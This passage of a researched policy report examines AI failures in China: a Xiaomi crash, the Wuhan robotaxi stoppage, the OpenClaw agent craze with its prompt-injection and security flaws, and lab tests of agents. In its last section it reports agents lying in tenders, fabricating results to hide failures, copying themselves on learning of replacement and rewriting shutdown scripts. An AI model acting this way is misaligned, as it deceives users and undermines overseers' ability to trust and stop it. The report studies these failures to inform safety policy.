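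A victim's mother helped make the crash public with a post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (Valiyathara, *China: Fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7*, 2025). Three days after the crash, Xiaomi said in a statement that it had given the driving data to the police (Caixin Global, *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions*, 2025). It also said that the car's emergency braking did not support obstacles of that type. Xiaomi therefore knew, or could have known, about this limit before it sold the car, and it would have learned the rest of what the crash revealed by testing the car at night against a concrete barrier on a track.

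On 19 September, 174 days after the crash, the market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 cars, nearly a third of the SU7s delivered, for a software update. It said that the driver-assistance system handled some extreme situations badly, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. The recalled cars were built up to 30 August 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, so Xiaomi kept building cars with the defect for five months after the crash.

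The defect was a plain error in recognising and reacting to a hazard. It is less clear how much it contributed to the three deaths, because the diversion and the driver's response also mattered. Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025) reports that within weeks of the crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test such features rigorously and stop exaggerating them, and that it published draft mandatory standards two days before the recall.

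### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service, with more than 1,000 driverless taxis in Wuhan. From 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, many of them stopped where they were, some on an expressway. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

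The response varied from car to car. One passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and got out safely. Another pressed it several times, was cut off each time, and then phoned more than 20 times before anyone answered (ifeng Tech (2026), in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*). A third, stuck on an elevated road and too frightened to get out, received a half-price coupon as compensation (王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*).

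Police blamed a system failure. The most specific account of the cause is unofficial, a post by the technology commentator 数智研究社 (2026) titled *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*. According to the post, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed their "minimum risk strategy", which was to stop on the spot. If that is right, the cars behaved as designed, and the error was in the design. Stopping may be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is a bad plan for a hundred cars on a city's main roads.

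The simple model of detection and harm does not fit this case well, because it treats each occurrence of a fault as a separate event. Here a single cause stopped a hundred cars at once. The first report came almost immediately, but most of the harm had already happened. Wide use made the stoppage impossible to miss but also spread it across the city. A pilot with five cars could have revealed the same design fault while causing only a small traffic jam.

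Baidu could have tested for this failure by cutting a car's connection on a closed road. A company can also simulate a hundred simultaneous calls to its emergency line, though that takes more effort. There had also been warnings. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan and blocked traffic, and in August 2024 Baidu suspended the service over a mapping fault, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026). Those faults may have had different causes, but they should still have prompted somebody to ask what would happen if the whole fleet stopped.

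The authorities acted much faster than they had over delivery deadlines. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Regulators then stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide and told cities to review their safety, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They gradually resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June. By early August passengers could again call cars in a few outlying districts. A final draft of a national standard, completed in June, requires a car that loses its connection to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself.

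Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily found no explanation in early September either. In the meantime, Baidu updated its terms of service to list network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they order a car. A proper account of the fault would have been more useful to other robotaxi companies than this warning is to passengers.

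The problem also occurs outside China. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped in place. A small fleet can also expose a dangerous system. The company Hello began a robotaxi trial in the smaller city of Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars hit something and did not stop immediately, and in December another trapped a pedestrian underneath it. Hello's service there then closed.

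### What the cases have in common

| Case | Kind of failure | People exposed | Who made it public | First company response | Remedy | Could a test before launch have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery deadlines and routes | Arguably alignment; the bad routes were errors | Over 6 million couriers, and other road users | Riders, researchers and journalists | One day after the 2020 investigation, about three years after police figures showed danger | Partial, still spreading in August 2026 | Routes: yes. Deadlines: only with repeated tests |
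| 360 children's watch | Error and breach of content rules | Unknown | A parent | Same day | Content removed, date unclear | Yes |
| Yuanbao's insults | Error, close to alignment | Tens of millions of daily users | Users | One day | Insults returned after about six weeks | Yes, but only with long conversations |
| Xiaomi SU7 | Error | Drivers and passengers of 116,887 cars | A victim's mother, among others | Three days | Recall after 174 days | Yes |
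| Wuhan robotaxis | Error | Passengers in about 100 cars, and traffic around them | Passengers and police | Service suspended the next day | Partial return after four months, cause undisclosed | Yes |

In every row, people outside the company made the fault public. The companies responded quickly, but a quick apology was a poor guide to how long the repair would take. Tencent replied in a day, but the insults came back. Xiaomi issued a statement in three days, but the recall took almost six months.

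Simple tests, such as putting a barrier on a test track, disconnecting a car or asking a watch a child's question, would have revealed most of these faults before millions of people used the products. This weakens the case for broad deployment as a way of finding faults. Yuanbao is the best counterexample, because few testers would think to ask for the same New Year picture again and again, as ordinary users do.

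Each of the five faults was also noticeable to the people it affected. A rider knows when a deadline is impossible, and a passenger knows when the taxi has stopped. None of the cases resembles the assistant that quietly closes residents' complaints and reports good results. A failure like that can't appear in the table until somebody recognises it, so its absence isn't evidence that Chinese systems don't behave that way. The same caution applies to hospitals, courts and government offices, where the tools have fewer users who might post a screenshot, and those users may have professional reasons not to.

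Misuse is common in China, as the CAC's 2026 campaign showed, but the table excludes it because misuse reveals more about the safeguards around a system than about the system's own behaviour.

### Why databases give no failure rate

Two collections try to record AI incidents worldwide. Members of the public submit news coverage to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review the entries. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the database's reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which searches the news and writes summaries.

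A count of Chinese entries in either would be a poor measure of how often AI fails in China, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an incident. AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* lists the Wuhan stoppage, which involved about a hundred cars, as one incident, the same as a collision between a single Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian.

The OECD's monitor divides events differently. It has three entries for the Xiaomi crash: *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* from April 2025, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* from July, and *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* from September. Yuanbao has separate entries for January and February, which is reasonable. But the watches and learning devices of at least three manufacturers share a single entry. Counting entries would therefore give one car crash three times the weight of a fault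 across a whole class of children's products.

Language is another source of bias. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, an early post from the AI Incident Database, acknowledged that the database was then only in English and that most people submitting incidents came from the English-speaking world. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day as one way to detect AI incidents. A fault that only a local Chinese newspaper covers may never reach either collection.

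The bias is weaker for famous cases. Caixin Global, Sixth Tone and TechNode all report Chinese technology news in English, and TechNode took its Yuanbao stories from a Chinese site within days. So the largest scandals do reach the databases, though sometimes with few reports. The Wuhan stoppage, which halted permits across the country, had only three. The bias probably affects smaller faults most, and those are the ones a deployment-first strategy is supposed to reveal early.

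These problems affect other countries too. Our World in Data notes that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents wherever there is less media coverage. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify the same database's reports, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. The American record is also incomplete, but a comparison of the two countries' totals would mostly reflect differences in their English-language press coverage.

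### Censorship and the speed of social media

Chinese social media can be very effective at alerting companies to consumer faults. The company's founder answered the parent with the watch the same day. The Yuanbao user's post had disappeared from RedNote by the following Monday, for reasons nobody explained, but other people had already copied his screenshots and video, and news outlets had reported them. A company with tens of millions of users and several strong competitors has good reason to answer such complaints quickly.

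Public complaints can also be false. After the Wuhan stoppage, malicious complaints and invented stories about Baidu spread online. 王 reports that an investigation traced some of them to paid posters and that Baidu went to the police. A developer who wanted to learn from public complaints would first have to work out which were real.

Whether a true complaint survives censorship depends a good deal on its subject. In March 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an interview with Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared early information about Covid-19 although her hospital had told her to keep quiet. The interview disappeared within hours, and readers passed it on in emoji and with the words in reverse order to get past the censors. In September *Renwu* published its investigation of delivery deadlines, and the original link on Weibo alone drew 3.16 million views. Two months later the CAC itself was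 urging companies not to make consumers "prisoners" of algorithms.

The obvious difference is that the first article embarrassed public authorities, while the second embarrassed two large companies when the government was about to tighten its control over the technology industry. Even on delivery work, news of workers' strikes and protests is quickly censored, according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*. It was therefore safer for riders to complain about an algorithm than to organise against it.

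Censorship can also remove harmless posts by accident. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes people who lost their WeChat and QQ accounts over a sentence about quiet, uneventful days. The sentence happened to contain the characters of Xi Jinping's name, separated by other characters. The report also says a mild post about Beijing's ban on keeping drones was deleted, part of a pattern in which even uncritical comment on security measures is removed.

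This matters more as AI moves from shops and phones into public administration, because residents who post about its failures are then criticising their city, rather than Tencent for a chatbot's insult. If a resident posts that the city's assistant closed his complaint, local officials may find it easier to have the post removed than to have the assistant repaired.

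## What happened when AI agents spread through China in early 2026?

An AI agent called OpenClaw became a craze in China in early 2026. The industry ministry published its first warning on 5 February, and a month later several city districts began offering money to people who built businesses on OpenClaw. TC260 did not finish its guide to using agents safely until 1 July.

OpenClaw's spread through China in early 2026 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a deployment-first strategy, because many people with little training gave a new kind of system control of their computers within weeks. It has no control group, since Americans were installing the same software at the same time. OpenClaw connects a language model to a computer's files and tools, and it can be powerful if the user chooses a strong model. China's filing rules did little to slow its spread, because installing an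 agent on a laptop does not count as offering a service to the public.

### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025 as ClawdBot. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes it as an assistant that runs on a personal computer, takes orders through chat apps, reads and writes files, and manages calendars. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI and moved the project to an open-source foundation, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Chinese users called running the agent "raising a lobster", after its red logo.

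The main Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation of AI agents, and Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot released their own versions (Fortune, 2026). People who still found installation difficult could pay strangers on social media to do it for them.

Local governments began backing OpenClaw in March. On 6 March hundreds of developers reportedly queued in Shenzhen to try it (Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*). The next day the city's Longgang district published a draft support package. Within a week, five districts in other cities followed, offering a single recipient up to 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million (Yuqi Cheng, 2026, *China's OpenClaw push*). Beijing and Shanghai offered nothing specific to OpenClaw. On 14 March Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" where Moonshot's engineers installed the agent for free (KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes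 latest AI craze for China's local governments*).

Central agencies were more cautious. Government offices and state-owned companies told staff not to install OpenClaw on their devices, citing leaks and accidental deletion of data, according to a Reuters report relayed by Futurism. But some officials were already using such agents. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "digital employee", nicknamed Government Lobster, that runs on a government network.

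Nobody knows how many people in China used OpenClaw. The available counts cover only copies that researchers could detect from the internet. They come from Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026), the security firm SecurityScorecard, as reported by Techzine, and China's national cybersecurity notification centre, which published an official count.

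| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Worldwide | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Over 21,000 | Second to the United States |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | 37%, or about 14,900 |
| 13 March | National notification centre | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | – |

The official figures give China about 11% of the world's visible copies of OpenClaw, while SecurityScorecard's give it 37%. longform.social (2026), which reports the later Censys figure, explains that the counters use different methods, and that some counts miss owners who still run the agent but have closed the port it normally uses. The counts are therefore a better measure of careless installation than of use. Interest may also have faded quickly. Global Voices reports that in less than a month many people without technical skills had found the agent too difficult, slow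 and expensive to set up.

### Break-ins, misread orders and disobedience

Most of the documented trouble involved ordinary computer security. According to the notification centre, OpenClaw by default accepted connections from any internet address without requiring a login, and it stored chat records and passwords for other services as plain text. The centre also examined 3,016 plugins, which add new skills to the agent, and found malicious code in 336 (about 11%). SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take over 12,812 of the copies it found, nearly a third, by running their own commands on them (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*).

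Attackers did get in, and the OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) lists data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud, though the machine-written summary doesn't give the number of victims. Qihoo 360, the company behind the insulting children's watch, released a version meant to be safer, called "Security Claw", but accidentally included a private encryption key in the installation package. The key could have let attackers intercept users' communications (OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026)). The leak resulted from a mistake by the company's staff, not from the agent's behaviour.

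Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them as if they came from its owner. The agent does something its owner did not intend, but the attacker chose the goal. It makes more sense to treat this as a security weakness than as an alignment failure, because the remedy is to keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions.

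An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. CNCERT, China's national emergency response team for computer networks, warned separately about "misoperation", in which the agent misunderstands an order and deletes emails or important production data (Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026)). This had already happened to some users. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), from late February, describes agents deleting emails and the contents of hard drives, but does not place these cases in China.

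Shanghai Jian Qiao University's IT notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, adds that such mistakes are especially noticeable when the user has chosen a small or old model. This weakens the argument that it is safer to learn from failures in modest systems, since even a weak model can destroy years of work if it has permission to delete files.

The evidence of unwanted spending is weaker. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some users in China got unexpected bills because the agent ran continuously. An unsourced article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, mentions users whose credit cards had reached their limits and others who owed tens of thousands of yuan within three days. According to the article, stolen access keys caused at least some of these debts, so thieves may have done the spending. Neither account describes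 an agent deciding to buy something its owner didn't want.

The same OECD entry reports academic papers with made-up references. The references are plain errors by the system, while submitting the papers as genuine research is misuse.

In the strict sense, an alignment failure would be an agent that registers an instruction and does something else. Chinese officials warned of this, with the notification centre writing that OpenClaw can exceed its authority and ignore users' instructions. In a notice carried by the news site Huanqiu, officials also warned industrial companies that OpenClaw might disregard an operator's valid commands and issue wrong ones, which could stop a production line or wreck equipment. But neither notice describes a case, and both attribute the danger to poor control of permissions.

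Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old messages from an inbox, and it deletes everything. If it misjudged what "old" meant, it made an error. If the user told it to stop and it carried on to finish the job, that would be much closer to an alignment failure, unless the message never reached the model. Someone would need the agent's log to tell these cases apart, and the people most likely to lose their files were beginners, who might not have known that a log existed.

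Users may also welcome behaviour that would worry a safety researcher. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, describes a livestream in which the entrepreneur Fu Sheng showed off his agent to 550,000 people. The agent had traced a recurring fault in his website to OpenClaw's code and reported the bug to the project's online community on its own initiative. Fu presented this as a selling point, and OpenClaw's developers fixed two of the six further bugs the agent reported. But an agent that posts to a public forum without being asked could also post something confidential.

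### From first warning to standard

On 5 February the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose systems to attacks and leaks (Reuters, *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*, 2026). After the Shenzhen queue, warnings came almost daily. Xinhua published one on 8 March, and on 10 March CNCERT called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). A day later the ministry's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts" (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026). Some of the advice, such as keeping complete logs and having a person approve important operations, would help with misread instructions as well as break-ins.

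The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, followed on 17 March with a manual on "raising lobsters" safely. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260 released a draft practice guide on 31 March. The draft covers an agent from installation to removal, and the final version asks organisations to assess an agent's security before using it, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026).

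The table shows the delays from two dates: 31 January, when the Censys count found that China already had the second-largest number of exposed copies, and 6 March, the day of the Shenzhen queue.

| Step | Date | Days after 31 January | Days after 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's warning | 5 February 2026 | 5 | 29 days before |
| CNCERT's alert | 10 March | 38 | 4 |
| Ministry of State Security's manual | 17 March | 45 | 11 |
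| CNCERT's advice for four groups | 22 March | 50 | 16 |
| TC260's draft guide | 31 March | 59 | 25 |
| TC260's final guide | 1 July | 151 | 117 |
| Mandatory standard due | Late December 2027 | About 695 | About 661 |

The last row comes from an order of 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). It gives the drafters, who include CNCERT and the state telecoms company China Mobile, 18 months to write mandatory basic security requirements for agents, whereas everything earlier in the table is advice. If the drafters meet the deadline, China will have a binding standard nearly 23 months after the first warning.

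TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents in the spring. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, on subjects including testing, cooperation between agents and the classification of uses by risk. Its main concerns are leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would matter if an agent ignored its instructions.

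The government also continued to promote agents. On 8 May the CAC, the industry ministry and the state planning agency issued joint opinions on regulating and developing them. The agencies called for national standards to help agents connect with one another, according to Ma (2026) in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Agents are more useful when they can easily find and instruct each other, but one agent's mistake can then spread further.

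### What was already known elsewhere

Researchers outside China had found most of the security problems before the Chinese boom. The security company DepthFirst discovered a flaw in OpenClaw in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). Between 27 January and 1 February, researchers found more than 230 malicious plugins. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relayed that finding on 4 February in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a day before China's first alert. Reports of deleted emails had also appeared by the end of February.

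*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April, or more than six a day. Only 11 of them concern the agent's context window, the text the model uses to decide what to do. Advisories normally describe software weaknesses that somebody can locate and patch, so the low number doesn't mean that the model's decisions were sound.

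Ordinary users' reports can add to such work, but someone has to sift them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) describes a search through more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw on Reddit, an American discussion site. Only 162 were relevant to security. Together with 180 problem reports from GitHub, they yielded 543 suggestions for making the agent safer. Mass use was a useful source of suggestions, but most of them probably came from outside China.

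The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Chinese researchers from a government think tank and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a patch, and that the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing OpenClaw. The fraud risk from paid installers seems to come from the Chinese craze, because it arises when people badly want an agent but can't install one themselves.

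The larger effect was political. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March and soon made agents one of its priorities for the year. It is hard to say how much of this was due to OpenClaw, because officials were already drafting standards for agents and 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February. The craze probably sped up work that was going to happen anyway.

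Mass use of agents in China added little to what was known about alignment failures. In September, the Ministry of State Security cited an incident involving OpenAI's agents as an example of agents helping one another evade restrictions (Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026)). The incident came from the American developer's tests, even though China had thousands of agents of its own by then.

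Other governments took longer than China to publish official guidance. On 30 April the US National Security Agency joined Australian and other agencies in publishing advice on agents in general (NSA (2026)), 39 days after CNCERT's advice for four groups. On 14 May Singapore published a case study on using OpenClaw responsibly (IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026)), followed two weeks later by a security advisory. China's central agencies had more reason to hurry because the country's districts were paying people to use the software.

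### Did the warnings work?

On a favourable reading, this was a feedback loop that worked within weeks. Officials issued their first warning within days of the first large count, and had tailored advice ready 16 days after the Shenzhen queue. The warnings also reached people. According to AI Safety in China, the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded an article about CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times. The cloud platforms that helped the agent spread could also help make it safer. SecurityScorecard found that 45% of the exposed copies were on Alibaba Cloud, so that one company could have made nearly half of them safer by changing its settings. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, has concentrated on testing cloud providers for this reason.

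The order of events supports the less favourable reading. Longgang published its offer 30 days after the ministry's warning and held its conference, with free installations, four days after CNCERT's alert. The districts already had evidence of risk and promoted the agent anyway. This fits Sheehan's account of local officials who expect rewards for advancing Beijing's priorities. The number of exposed copies that Censys found worldwide tripled between the end of January and the end of March. Some owners in China may have secured their copies after reading the warnings, but the warnings' effect there is unknown because no one has published repeated counts for China by the same method.

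Advice to users also left the software's security largely up to its developers. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Beginners are the least likely to turn the sandbox on.

Both readings are right about security, where China was quick to warn and slow to require anything. Users' complaints had little to do with the speed of the warnings. A security firm can scan the internet for open ports and inspect plugins before any user notices a problem or is harmed. But no scan will find an agent that has misread an instruction or exceeded it unnoticed. How often those faults are reported depends on the agents' owners, and the wide release of OpenClaw did nothing to raise that rate.

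The next wave of agents may be even harder to observe. AIIA (2026), a guide from the AI Industry Alliance, describes pilots in finance, manufacturing and government that run on isolated internal networks with as few permissions as possible. This is much safer than an open port on a public cloud, but it also prevents outside researchers from observing the agents. The districts could have required subsidy recipients to keep logs and report every unintended deletion, payment or message. With a few thousand subsidised agents and a record of how many tasks each had done, they could have estimated how often these unintended actions happened.

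## What do tests of Chinese models find that public use has not?

Researchers have repeatedly caught AI agents built on Chinese models lying, hiding failed work and ignoring limits. Public use in China has exposed very little of this. One likely reason is that researchers who set up a test know what happened, while users often have only the agent's account.

The broadest survey of the evidence is Reuters' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), which covers more than 200 documents, from university papers to technical reports. The reporters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested boundaries. Most were controlled experiments, and many were designed to provoke failures. They found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown.

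### Lying to win and hiding failure

In March 2026, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had agents compete for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent received descriptions of its product and the customer's requirements, then made a bid. Agents running on Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview each lied at least once in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents could learn from earlier rounds, though this must refer to a different measure, since a rate of 88% can rise by only 12 points. American models in the same test gave similar results.

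This was an alignment failure if the seller expected an honest bid, but not if it only cared about winning. In a real tender, either kind of seller might not complain, and the customer would probably discover the false claims only after signing. This matters in practice in China, where government guidance issued in May 2026 lists bidding and tendering among the uses for agents.

Another experiment is closer to the assistant that quietly closes residents' complaints. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents, some on Chinese models and some on American ones, tasks with broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Some agents guessed the answer, substituted a different source, simulated results or made up files instead of reporting failure. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the researchers distinguish this from ordinary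 hallucination because the agents had enough information to detect the failure. The researchers could recognise a fabricated file because they had planted the obstacles, but an office worker who receives the same file may have no reason to doubt it.

Some cases arose outside experiments designed to provoke them. An Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected to an outside machine without being told to and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to fake user requests. In both cases, the evidence came from people or software monitoring the system from inside.

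The coding assistant of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, may be an exception. Users reported that it had secretly sent all the code in their projects to servers abroad, and in September the company disabled some features and began a safety review. Public use exposed an alignment failure if the model decided to upload the code, but not if Z.ai's programmers had built the upload into the product, because then the model did nothing unintended.

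### Harmful shortcuts and surplus copies

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents put finishing a task ahead of ethics. An AI model wrote dilemmas in coding, health care, cybersecurity and finance. The agent chose each action from a fixed list, half of it acceptable and half harmful, and the model then reported the consequences and updated the situation. In health care, for example, one harmful action was to blame a misdiagnosis on the patient's medical history.

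The tests covered ten models, five Chinese and five American. Most had a misalignment rate above 65%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 98%. Without feedback from the surroundings, the rate reached 98.7%.

These rates are hard to interpret. An agent choosing at random would pick a harmful action half the time. The software rewrote each story until the conflict was sharp enough. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest reported rate of the ten models, also generated the scenarios and simulated the environment. The experiment is good evidence that models from both countries will choose a harmful action under strong pressure, but a poor guide to how often they meet such pressure.

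Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab (2025) used a more ordinary task in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. When requests surged, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds. It could do this by starting more copies of itself, though nobody told it to. The researchers counted how often it started more copies than the task needed. They ran each model ten times, and the table shows seven of the results.

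| Model | Country | Trials with too many copies | Copies started in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | China | 100% | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | China | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | China | 80% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10% | 20 |
| o4-mini | US | 60% | 32 |
| GPT-4o | US | 10% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 0% | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged two new copies per trial, which was apparently enough. GPT-4o overshot only once, but it must have started about 20 copies in that trial. Across this task and another in which the agent faced termination, more than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to copy themselves without control. However, ten trials are so few that a model that never overshot could still have a true overshoot rate as high as 26%.

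The term "self-replication" makes this sound more dangerous than it was. Companies routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and the agents had been given the tools to do so. The usual harm from extra copies would be a large computing bill.

In a variation more relevant to alignment, the researchers forbade four models from using the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the order to keep the service running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, and o4-mini's copying rate fell from 90% of trials to 20%. But Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, still copied itself in 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the ban in every trial but never started more copies than the task needed, so measuring only excess copies would not reveal its violations.

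Fudan University reported a more worrying kind of copying in March 2025. According to Stan, a system running Qwen-2.5-72B learned that it would be replaced and copied itself to another computer without being told to. By late 2026 that model was modest, so researchers could study the behaviour without waiting for a frontier system or deploying a model in thousands of offices.

### Do Chinese models behave worse?

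The evidence doesn't show a clear national difference. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) counts the runs in which agents under pressure to achieve a result seriously violated a constraint. Five Chinese models had 133 such runs between them, and five American models had 130. Assuming every model faced the same scenarios, the two groups were almost level, but individual models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had no such runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 17, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 49.

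The researchers then asked each model to judge its own runs. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview recognised 22 of its 23 violations as unethical, and GLM-5.1 recognised 19 of 20. This is a problem for China's filing test, which judges a model by its answers to questions. A model could explain well why falsifying records is wrong and then falsify them to meet a target.

It is less clear whether stronger models hide their misbehaviour better. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American AI safety nonprofit, told Reuters that the Chinese cases were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He expects misbehaviour to become more competent, and so harder to respond to, as agents improve. But Wang and colleagues found that better reasoning moved models away from strategic deception and towards direct violations, which should be easier to spot. Shanghai AI Lab's later report, *Frontier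 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), found that larger models in the same family were more prone to copy themselves. It also found that some highly capable models had a perfect safety record, so training matters as well as capability.

### How well do contrived tests predict ordinary use?

A test can show what a model does in a given situation, but the harm in daily use also depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose one office task in 10,000 puts an agent in a conflict as sharp as those in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and the agent takes the harmful option 65% of the time. It would then do so in 6.5 of every 100,000 tasks. That is about once every 15 days in an office that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a day, and 650 times a day in a country with 10 million daily tasks. The 65% comes from a laboratory, but the one in 10,000 is an invented figure that only records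 of real work could replace with a measurement.

Models can also recognise a test. In November 2026, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* reported that DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. But the evaluators found that the model often showed awareness that it was being evaluated on standard tests, including one for resistance to shutdown, and they advised caution about the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, but it might also treat the shutdown as a puzzle and act in ways it wouldn't with a real operator.

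With DeepSeek's guardrails on, the figure fell to 12%. Guardrails are extra safeguards around a model, and a company or hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone does not have them. Under a deployment-first strategy, testing the developer's guarded service may therefore reveal little about how a hospital's own copy behaves.

Tests reveal more the closer they come to ordinary work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a two-week live trial in which 20 AI researchers used agents with email, a chat service, lasting memory and control of files. Some of the researchers' requests were hostile and others were ordinary. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the computer's files showed that it had not. The complaints assistant had almost exactly the same fault. The trial needed only 20 users to find it,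 compared with the hundreds of millions who use Chinese chatbots, because these 20 could check the agents' reports against what had actually happened.

### Who tracks the risk in China?

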